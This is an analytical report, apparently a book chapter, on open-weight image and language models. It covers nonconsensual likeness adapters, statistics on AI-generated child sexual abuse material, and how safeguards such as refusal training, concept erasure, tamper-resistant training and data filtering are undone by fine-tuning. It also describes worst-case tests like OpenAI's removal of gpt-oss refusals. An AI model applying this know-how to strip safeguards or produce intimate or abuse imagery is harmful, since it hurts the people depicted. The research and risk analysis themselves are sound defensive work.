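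A project at Columbia University used adapters to study photographic style. In Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI’s Mysterious “Black Box”?*, the art historian Noam Elcott and the educational technologist Tim Trombley describe asking Stable Diffusion XL for a Dorothea Lange photograph of a mother and child on the back of a truck. Lange documented rural poverty in the United States during the Great Depression, but the model gave the mother and child smooth skin, white teeth and clean clothes, like actors in a Hollywood publicity picture. Elcott and Trombley blame this on developers, who favour images that users have rated as attractive.

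Elcott and Trombley trained one adapter on roughly 1,000 of Dorothea Lange's photographs and another on 1,400 by Gordon Parks, all in the public domain and held by the Library of Congress. Training took several days on one consumer graphics card. With the adapters, the generated pictures looked much more like Depression-era photographs, although the hands were still malformed. They saved each adapter at several stages of training and never preferred the last, because by then the style was so strong that figures had extra limbs and objects lost their shape. With the same prompt and starting noise, an adapter might draw a banker as a woman at one stage and as a man at the next, and Elcott and Trombley could not explain why.

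Only Elcott and Trombley judged these results, but they kept the other settings fixed, so the comparison is easy to follow. They expected the same work on newer models to take months on their computer, which was probably too pessimistic. Grimes and Harrison trained their adapter for FLUX.1-dev, a newer and larger model, on a single workstation, though with far fewer pictures.

### Models of real people

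Users apply the same technique to people who have not agreed to it. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) collected the public details of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai from the platform's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four fifths were also tagged as LoRAs. Some of the people depicted were not famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

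Wagner and Cetinic obtained a similar figure using a marker in Civitai's data for models that imitate a real person, rather than the uploaders' tags. They found the marker on 33,804 adapters, about 15 percent of those on the site. After software cleaned up the names and removed fictional characters, groups and uncertain cases, 16,078 individuals remained. The two counts agree closely, so neither is likely to be badly wrong, although both describe the same platform over the same period.

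A small number of people did much of this work. The 34,439 variants came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these accounts had uploaded only one variant, while one had uploaded 975. Uploaders could receive tips in Civitai's virtual currency, but tips for all these models totaled only about $1,500 in value, or roughly ten cents per thousand downloads, so they are unlikely to have been the main motive for most uploaders.

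To look more closely at a smaller set, Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or FLUX in the name, left out rarely downloaded ones, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, including 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion models and 29 percent of the FLUX models. Nearly all of these 2,080 were on Civitai, with fewer than 200 on Hugging Face. Judging by their names, 96 percent of the people they were meant to depict were women.

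It is harder to tell how many of these models people used for sexual images. In the large set, 14.5 percent had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2 percent had "nude" and 0.1 percent "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the more explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could show what uploaders advertised but not what the models produced for users.

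The paper also reports that as few as 20 images, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory are enough to make such a variant. These figures come from model descriptions, guidance on Civitai and a video tutorial, not from an experiment. Some of the most popular models used around 200 images. The lower figures are believable because DreamBooth needed fewer photographs and less time, although it ran on a data-centre card. A convincing likeness may take more effort.

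### What users post

Wagner and Cetinic also collected data on 40.6 million images that users posted on Civitai. The share classified as not safe for work rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. This category includes everything above the platform's mildest rating, such as violent images and pictures of people in revealing clothes, so it is broader than pornography. The software that helps assign these ratings also tends to misclassify pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men.

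In a sample of 40,636 images, another program found about six female figures for every male one. It estimated their average ages at 24 for the female figures and 31 for the male ones. This program makes mistakes too, particularly with darker-skinned people, but they are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

People who download models without training them also get images shaped by the trainers' preferences. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai the single-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings. The women were mostly naked, while the men often wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models also showed a bias, but a weaker one. Some of the ten models specialised in sexual content, so the results apply to popular models on one platform, not to retraining in general.

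Part of the bias may come from the software that many creators use to label their pictures, because labelling by hand is slow. Wagner and Cetinic looked for traces of these labels in the 40,000 most downloaded files and identified the labelling software for about 11,000. More than 70 percent of those had labels from systems trained on an anime image board, where many of the labels are sexual. A creator can use such a system on ordinary photographs without intending to sexualise anyone.

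Of the files with readable training text, about half had at least one sexual label, and 5.6 percent had terms for sexualised depictions of young children. Software wrote many of these labels, so they are imperfect evidence of what the training pictures showed. Platforms still have good reason to inspect the files with terms for sexualised depictions of young children.

### What people pay for

Ghosh and colleagues studied demand more directly through Civitai's bounties. They collected all 4,847 publicly available requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Most of these (2,984) asked for LoRA adapters, which clients could use repeatedly, while 1,475 asked for finished images. Payments averaged between five and six dollars and totaled about $27,000, not counting what some clients paid outside the official system.

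About 48 percent of the requests were for adult content or came with adult example pictures, and from September 2024 these made up more than half of new requests. Ghosh and colleagues used a stricter definition of adult content than Wagner and Cetinic, excluding pictures that only showed revealing clothes. The next largest group, at 30 percent, was requests for fictional characters.

Nearly 7 percent of the requests (323) were for pictures or models of real people. Of these, 289 concerned women and 31 men. The most active fifth of the clients posted 56 percent of these requests. Only 24 were openly sexual, but that count is a poor guide to eventual use, because someone who receives an adapter for a person's face can combine it with another adapter for sexual images.

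The count of 323 is probably too low. A language model sorted the requests, and a person checked those it had labelled as involving real people, but not all of the rest. For requests with explicit example pictures, the team gave the model only the title and description, because it refused to process the images. It could therefore have missed real people who appeared only in the pictures.

In four cases, the client claimed to be asking for pictures of themselves or their spouse. One made this claim only after other users questioned the request. Those users could not tell from Civitai's public discussion whether the person in the pictures had agreed.

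### Synthetic child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the charity that worked with Black Forest Labs on its training data, searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and responds to reports from the public. According to *Harm without limits* (2026), IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Girls appeared in 97 percent of the illegal AI-generated images. AI-generated material was still a relatively small part of the CSAM the charity dealt with.

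More recent figures cover only still images. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts judged 6,310 AI-generated images to be illegal abuse material in the first half of 2026. That was 40 percent more than they had found in the whole of 2025.

The growth rate of AI-generated child sexual abuse material depends heavily on the unit counted. Between 2024 and 2025, the total number of images and videos rose by 14 percent, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Over the same period, the number of reports containing such material rose by 154 percent, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of videos increased by more than the total did. If the IWF counted both years in the same way, the number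 of still images fell by about a third in 2025, and the rise in 2026 started from a low year.

These numbers count only the material analysts found. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, which probably explains part of the increase in videos.

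The IWF considers LoRA a major cause of the spread of synthetic CSAM, because it lowers the skill and cost needed to customise a model. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors and other children in the public eye. A model trained on pictures of a victim lets offenders keep producing new abuse images of that child. The files are small and work offline, so offenders can keep copying and using them after a platform removes them.

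The 202 models are direct evidence that offenders modify and exchange image models. It is less clear how much of the material comes from these models, because offenders also use "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and chatbots that supply images. Hidden data in a picture sometimes reveals which model and adapter produced it, but users can delete this data.

### What public listings miss

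Six of the 19 creators whom Kang and colleagues interviewed shared their models only in private groups. Dryden's models never left the team's computers, and the models on the dark-web forum were not listed on ordinary platforms. The counts from Civitai and Hugging Face include none of this work. Some of it is harmless and some is severe abuse, so nobody can tell whether the public listings make modified models look more or less harmful overall than they are.

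The counts are also somewhat old. All three studies of Civitai stop by January 2025, before the platform tightened its rules on models of real people. The figures show that at least 34,000 such variants were available then, but not how many people have them now.

A download count is a poor measure of use, because one person may download a model several times and never run it, while another may download it once and generate thousands of pictures. Posted images also give only partial evidence, because users choose what to show and the platform's rules influence that choice.

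The categories do not match harm exactly. A sexual drawing of an invented adult counts as not safe for work, although it depicts no real person. A model of a politician may be used for satire. A model of an actress may carry no sexual tag and still produce intimate images of her without her consent.

To calculate the harmful share of all use, a researcher would need to know how many pictures people make with each model. Suppose 15 of a platform's 100 adapters imitate real people, as on Civitai. If users make 10 pictures with each of those 15 and 1,000 with each of the others, pictures from the 15 are about 0.2 percent of the total. If the numbers are reversed, they are about 95 percent. The public listing would be the same in both cases. When people run models on their own computers, no platform records how many pictures they make.

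## Which safeguards last when users can change the weights?

When people run a released model themselves, the only safeguards left are those that came with the files. Some are separate filters, which leave the model itself unchanged. Refusal training and concept erasure adjust the weights of a finished model, and some newer methods try to make these adjustments hard to reverse. Data filtering acts earliest, keeping unwanted material out of the training set so that the model does not learn it.

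A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much data, training and money it takes to undo the safeguard by modifying the model. Researchers mostly measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which updates the weights once using a small batch of examples.

### Filters and refusal training

Anyone with the files can turn off a separate filter, so its tamper resistance is zero steps. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this was true of the filter for sexual pictures that came with the first version of Stable Diffusion. A filter still helps people who want one, such as a business that doesn't want to show its customers explicit pictures.

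Refusal training is the usual safeguard for language models. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a polite refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The model then tends to refuse similar requests, but it still has the knowledge to answer them. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning usually adds a thin wrapper around existing capabilities.

According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone even the best safeguards of this kind within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Thousands of language models now in circulation are variants that users outside the laboratory fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

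### Erasing a concept

The closest equivalent for an image model is concept erasure, which trains the model to draw something else when a prompt asks for the unwanted concept. Gandikota and Materzyńska developed an early method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the concept's name and no pictures.

The method aims to make a picture less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

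P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here x is a picture, c is the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that the picture shows the concept. Suppose this is 0.8 for one picture and 0.1 for another. With η = 1, the erasure divides the first picture's likelihood relative to the second by eight.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for whole pictures, but a diffusion model's noise predictions show in which direction they rise or fall. The aim therefore translates into a target for the predicted noise. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which applies concept erasure to flow-matching models, gives ESD's loss in full. In the notation used earlier, it is

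L(θ) = E[ ‖ f(zₜ, t, c; θ) − ( f(zₜ, t; θ₀) − η [ f(zₜ, t, c; θ₀) − f(zₜ, t; θ₀) ] ) ‖² ]

Training changes θ, while the original weights, θ₀, stay fixed. Predictions without c are those for an empty prompt, so the square bracket is what the concept adds to the prediction. When a model generates a picture normally, the software exaggerates this difference to follow the prompt more closely. ESD trains the model to do the opposite, so that a prompt naming the concept steers the picture away from it. For example, if the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the block without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the concept adds 0.3. With η = 1, the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

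Training takes 1,000 steps, with one example per step. The developer also chooses which layers to change. If training changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture, an artist's style mostly disappears only when the prompt names that artist. Changing the other layers weakens the concept even when the prompt does not mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend changing these other layers to remove nudity, because a model can produce nudity that the user did not request.

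*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced the erasure method ESD, claimed that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, because the method changes the weights themselves. Later experiments contradict this. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) used ESD to erase ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, one at a time. After a short round of fine-tuning, a classifier recognised the erased object in 45.5 percent of the pictures meant to show it, up from 1.3 percent before. Newer models do not seem to be safer, since *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) reports recovering erased concepts in the transformer model FLUX.1-dev as well as in Stable Diffusion 1.4, across several erasure methods.

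### Concepts that come back by accident

A user can unintentionally bring back an erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless pictures. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on pictures of other objects. They also tried to erase self-harm, hate, violence and harassment.

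The table gives results for four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell shows how often the unwanted content appeared before and after the harmless fine-tuning.

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

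UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training them, was by far the most stable. But it hardly worked on unsafe content even before fine-tuning, when about two thirds of the test prompts still produced pictures that a classifier flagged. A developer who measured only how much fine-tuning changed the results would miss this.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. Erasing a concept and later training each change the weights in certain directions, and if the two sets of directions overlap at all, some of the concept returns. Pictures of other celebrities probably overlap a good deal with pictures of the erased ones, because both teach the model about faces. The fine-tuning data were therefore harmless but not wholly unrelated to the erased concept, and someone who trains a model on five photographs of a dog may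 see a smaller effect.

After fine-tuning, the erased concept sometimes appeared in response to prompts that didn't ask for it. For example, a prompt for an airplane could produce a car, which the team had erased. This happened with four of the seven methods in at least one test. Someone who fine-tunes a model that its developer describes as safe could therefore get unwanted pictures from an ordinary prompt.

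### Training that anticipates later fine-tuning

Erasure changes what the model does now but doesn't account for how a user might train it next. In tamper-resistant training, the developer accounts for this by simulating the user's fine-tuning and adjusting the weights so that such fine-tuning works badly.

Zheng and Yeh designed IMMA to do this for image models. The developer looks for weights θ that solve

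max over θ of L(x₂, c; θ, φ*), where φ* = arg min over φ of L(x₁, c; θ, φ)

Here L is the loss that the user's fine-tuning tries to reduce, c is the unwanted concept, and x₁ and x₂ are two separate batches of pictures showing it. The numbers the user would train, such as those in a LoRA adapter, are φ. The second part of the formula is the simulated user, who chooses φ to learn the concept as well as possible. The first part is the developer, who chooses θ so that even this best attempt goes badly. The algorithm repeats four steps:

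1. Draw the two batches of pictures.
2. Take one fine-tuning step as the user would, changing φ to lower the loss on the first batch.
3. If the user's method changes some of the model's own weights, copy the new values into θ.
4. Change the cross-attention weights in θ to raise the loss on the second batch.

The simulated user keeps its progress from one round to the next, because training it from scratch each time would take too much computation. The simulation is essential. When Zheng and Yeh left it out and only raised the loss, the model produced poor pictures even after someone trained it on an unrelated subject.

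Applying IMMA to the models with erased objects before repeating the fine-tuning reduced the share of pictures showing the erased object from 45.5 to 2.2 percent. However, the models' accuracy at drawing the nine objects they were supposed to keep also fell, from 70.6 to 49.3 percent.

Other results were weaker. Without IMMA, a model fine-tuned to restore the nudity it had lost still produced about 60 percent less than the original model, according to a detector. With IMMA, it produced about 80 percent less. IMMA also gave little protection against DreamBooth, which retrains more of the model. Across ten personal objects, IMMA reduced the likeness by an average of 2 percent on one automatic measure and 12 percent on another, and for two objects the likeness improved.

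Zheng and Yeh ran all these tests themselves, mostly with one unwanted concept at a time. Defences of this kind tend to do worse when other people test them. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In tests by outsiders, the most resistant safeguards have lasted only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, since 10,000 examples in batches of 16 make 625 steps. But the outside tests covered methods designed specifically to resist tampering, and models that resisted longer usually lost much of their general knowledge and fluency.

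A further obstacle with child sexual abuse material is that IMMA and similar methods need examples of what they are meant to block, which developers generally may not possess or train on. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on child safety, argue that much of AI safety research assumes access to data that the law rightly forbids. Testing a defence is also difficult, because deliberately generating the material is illegal in the United States. They add that few researchers have tried to stop a model from learning two permitted concepts together while still letting users train it on either one alone.

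### Keeping material out of the training data

Methods that change a finished model have to suppress something it has already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether a language model resists tampering better if it never learned the material. They chose biology related to biological weapons and measured the model's knowledge of it with questions that are harmless in themselves.

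Their filter works in two stages because the training data comprise hundreds of millions of documents. The team first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and so stayed in the data without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It distinguishes a text on the forbidden topics from, for example, a general biology lesson that uses the same words. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the main model.

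The team also tried a stricter filter without the classifier. It removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. Many of these were harmless, but the team preferred removing too much to missing something dangerous.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team had filtered the training data differently for each model.

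WMDP-Bio, the standard test of what the models knew, offers four answers per question, so guessing should give 25 percent. But a model that always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent. The team therefore kept only the 868 questions that other language models had failed to guess from the answers alone. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other school and university subjects, reading comprehension and common sense.

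To test tamper resistance, the team fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing topics. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which the team says is more than ten times what earlier methods achieved. Harmless fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text did not improve their knowledge of the forbidden biology at all. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method for models that are already trained, which uses adapters to scramble a model's internal vectors whenever it processes harmful text.

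A filtered model can still answer questions when the prompt includes a document with the answers. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such documents, and combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood every attack O'Brien and colleagues tried. They note that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

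The team also tried to make the filtered models misinformed, not just ignorant, by training them further on false documents about the forbidden topics. This did not help, and it often improved the models' test scores. The team suspects that even false information about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These results come from multiple-choice tests of small models, which their makers did not intend to compete with the best models of their size. The team ran the attacks itself and says that stronger ones might work better. Casper and O'Brien also helped write the survey by Casper and colleagues, so its favourable view of filtering is not independent confirmation.

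### Why filtering seems to work for some things and not others

Filtering has not always worked. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers running worst-case tests on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model, found that one version of filtering was ineffective for it. It is hard to tell why the outcome differed from that of *Deep Ignorance*, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it. Casper and colleagues conclude that the filter's details probably matter a great deal.

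The kind of text filtered out also matters. Two other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text from their training data, then trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Some of these models were easier to attack with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

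O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and tendencies. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents. A model that has never seen those documents cannot work the fact out from general text, so someone has to teach it. Being insulting, or trying to help with a harmful request, requires no particular fact. A model can put an insult together from ordinary vocabulary, so a few examples of what the user wants are enough to elicit the behavior.

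The two other teams also offer the explanation that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for tendencies but not for knowledge. Their account, which they present as speculation, fits the results so far but does not explain everything. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out a whole field of science seems to produce a lasting safeguard, while filtering out a narrow topic does not. Perhaps a model that knows the surrounding field needs few examples to fill in the missing topic.

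### Does filtering carry over to images?

An unwanted picture is more like an insult than a scientific fact, because a model can often assemble it from parts that are harmless on their own. Park and colleagues' models combined separate parts in this way to produce small blue circles.

Kale and colleagues tested this with a harmless combination in photographs of faces. They trained diffusion models on pictures of people with blond hair and people wearing glasses, but none that showed both. The models could still draw blond people with glasses, though they did so reliably only above a certain number of training pictures. Park and colleagues had found that ordinary prompts did not produce women with hats under similar conditions, so some pairs of concepts are harder to combine than others.

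Removing most of the pictures of one part may not keep a model below that threshold. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested the removal of children from training data, again with a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination. Current detection software could not find all the pictures of children, and the few that remained were enough to make the safeguard weak. The study concludes that such filtering offers limited protection in closed models and none in open-weight ones, where a user can restore the missing concept even if the filtering was perfect. The filtering also made the models worse at harmless pictures involving children.

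Other developers instead remove sexual material from the training data, as Black Forest Labs did for several categories. Stable Diffusion 2.0, an early example, was retrained from scratch on data without explicit pictures. Gandikota and colleagues gave it and version 1.4 the same 4,703 prompts, which researchers had collected because they tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the older model's pictures and 417 of the newer one's. The filtering may have roughly halved the problem, but was far from eliminating it.

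Users complained that version 2.0 also produced worse images. Gandikota and colleagues say it is hard to establish whether the filtering caused this. A proper test would require training a second large model that differed only in its data, which they say takes 150,000 processor hours.

Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a smaller scale in *Pristine Models*, using about a million pictures in 1,000 categories. They treated 131 categories of dogs and related animals as permitted and the other 869 as forbidden. They trained one model on everything and another on only the permitted pictures, then compared how well the two drew dogs. With a U-Net, leaving out the forbidden pictures lowered the share of generated pictures that looked realistic from 0.63 to 0.54, and the share of the real pictures' variety that the model covered from 0.68 to 0.57. With a transformer, variety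 fell from 0.71 to 0.56, but realism rose from 0.69 to 0.76.

In both cases, the model trained only on permitted pictures drew a narrower range of dogs. A picture of a forbidden object contains lighting, camera angles and backgrounds that would have helped the model draw permitted objects. The experiment discarded nearly nine tenths of the categories, so it probably exaggerates the loss of variety for a typical developer, who would discard fewer.

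To avoid this loss, Rajan and colleagues train on everything but try to keep the forbidden concepts in a separate part of the network. A language model splits each caption in two, so "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle" and "a dark object resting on sand". The first part goes to attention layers reserved for forbidden concepts, and the second to layers that all pictures share. After training, the developer deletes the reserved layers.

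With a transformer, the finished model drew the right kind of dog 91 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the model trained only on permitted pictures. The classifier recognised almost none of the forbidden objects. Its variety was 0.60, compared with 0.56 for the model trained only on permitted pictures and 0.71 for the ordinary model trained on everything.

A small demonstration with handwritten digits shows why the approach may have limited value for open weights. In the training data, the permitted digits 0 to 4 appeared only in thin strokes, while the forbidden digits 5 to 9 appeared in both thin and thick strokes. The finished model could still generate thick versions of the permitted digits. The method depends on this ability to recombine what the model has learned, but the same ability lets a model assemble a forbidden picture from permitted parts. The main measurements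 also cover what the model generates from prompts, not how much fine-tuning would restore the deleted concepts.

### Is a higher cost worth having?

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can at most make harmful modification burdensome. The results so far give some idea of how burdensome each safeguard makes it.

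| Safeguard | How long it lasted | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filter | No training needed to remove it | Anyone with the files can check |
| Refusal training | Dozens of steps | Outside researchers |
| Concept erasure | Often undone by harmless fine-tuning | Outside researchers |
| Tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps at best | Outside researchers |
| Data filtering, for biology in language models | Still substantial after 10,000 steps | Its own developers |

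The second row and the last differ little in computing cost. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, or 34 processor hours. That would cost about $37 at the A100 rental price quoted earlier, though the newer processors they used cost more. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run 10,000.

Getting the training data may be a more serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used documents from a project that had cost over $200,000, including the cost of its test questions. They estimate that assembling good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. Dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain than the harmless substitute they used, though nobody has measured how good the data must be for an attack to succeed.

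This argument is weaker for images. A model can learn a new person's likeness from a few photographs, and examples of most visual concepts are easy to find online. Laws against possessing abuse material restrict researchers who build defences, but the offenders who trade it break those laws anyway.

Making a safeguard expensive to remove deters people even less when they can share the altered model. If removal costs $20,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $2 per person. The celebrity variants on Civitai spread this way, with a few thousand accounts supplying millions of downloads. A user who finds a new model's safeguard too hard to remove can also go back to an older model without it.

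Making a safeguard harder to remove has some value even if a determined attacker can still defeat it. Most users never train a model, and many who do have no wish to remove its safeguards. For those who fine-tune for other purposes, the main risk is that ordinary fine-tuning brings the unwanted content back, and a safeguard that survives this protects them. Harder removal may also reduce the number of people who produce harmful variants. How much this helps depends on whether someone can find and remove the variants that the remaining few still make.

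## How should a developer decide whether to release weights?

Enough retraining can undo any safeguard in a released model, so a developer has the most influence before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of weights as one-directional, because a developer can release them at any time but can never take them back. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own language models.

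Restricting who may download the weights does not solve this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes how, in March 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. Someone soon leaked the weights, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to express concern.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. If people run it through a hosting company, that company knows which model is running, so the developer could at least ask it to watch for abuse.

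Before release, a developer can only test a model against methods known at the time, but users keep their copies of the weights and can try any method that researchers publish later. For example, ControlNet did not exist when Stable Diffusion came out, so nobody could have tested its effects before the release.

### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and 24 co-authors, from universities and from organisations including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, propose judging open models by their marginal risk. This is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. For each kind of misuse, they recommend six steps:

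1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as laws and filters.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the harm or get past those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

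The table applies the steps to two cases. The middle column gives Kapoor and colleagues' analysis of synthetic intimate imagery. The last column gives their assessment of a 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues on whether open language models could give people access to pandemic pathogens.

| Step | Synthetic intimate imagery | Biological knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of public figures or people they know | A person without training obtains and creates a pandemic pathogen |
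| Existing risk | Photo editors and face-swapping tools; one bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women | No analysis of what such a person could do without a model |
| Existing defences | Social media platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates this | Partial: covers the scarcity of expertise, but not controls on laboratory supplies |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Users can train a model on a specific person, and non-experts can then use it; several real incidents | No comparison with the internet or with closed models whose safeguards users bypass |
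| New defences | Not feasible for base models, which run on a laptop; feasible for variants made for abuse | Proposes liability and insurance, without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty | Older models will stay in use even if future ones have strong safeguards | Does not examine its assumptions |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose a considerable marginal risk for intimate imagery, but that the biology study they reviewed did not establish one. They reviewed seven studies of different kinds of misuse and considered the analysis incomplete in six, though they stress that an incomplete analysis can still reach the right conclusion.

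The two cases differ partly because an intimate image harms someone as soon as a person makes and shares it, while a person with biological text still needs materials and laboratory skill to cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues cite two experiments in which language models gave people little relevant information beyond what the internet gave them. But those experiments date from early 2024 at the latest, and by July 2025 OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as capable of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

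An estimate of marginal risk can therefore go out of date quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities as low because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 test of a related task, in which Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did so for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks were part of a research test, not a crime, but a company considering releasing a similar model today could not reasonably rely on the 2024 rating.

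### The choice of baseline

The result also depends on what the developer compares the new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use.

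For intimate imagery, the two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Kapoor and colleagues compared open models as a group with the tools that came before them. A company releasing an image model in 2026 could instead compare it with Stable Diffusion and the tens of thousands of variants that imitate real people, and conclude that one more model changes little. That comparison would have to cover ease of use as well as picture quality, because a model that can edit a single photograph without any training makes forgery easier for people who would never have trained an adapter.

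Small increases in risk can also compound. If each of ten releases raises a risk by 5 percent over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63 percent.

Some companies' safety policies let them weaken their own protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes marginal risk as sensible in general but lists several problems with using it this way. A company can't easily measure a competitor's model or confirm that its protections are weaker. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, probably increase with the number of users even if a similar product already exists. One company's lapse could also lead many others to lower their standards at once.

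*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the moral objection that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an acceptable excuse for endangering people's lives, and argues that developers should coordinate to avoid building systems with unacceptable risks. This is a good argument against using marginal risk as the only test, but it is less helpful to a company whose competitors have already released an equivalent model, since withholding its own would prevent little harm. If a developer reports results against both baselines, others can at least see how much its claim of low risk depends on what competitors have already released.

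Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle a release decision by itself. It offers no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its language model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before publishing the weights. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not build one like it from scratch.

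The team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. It did not test a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because it considered gpt-oss far from a level that would raise concern.

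The closed baseline was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The open baselines for biology were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

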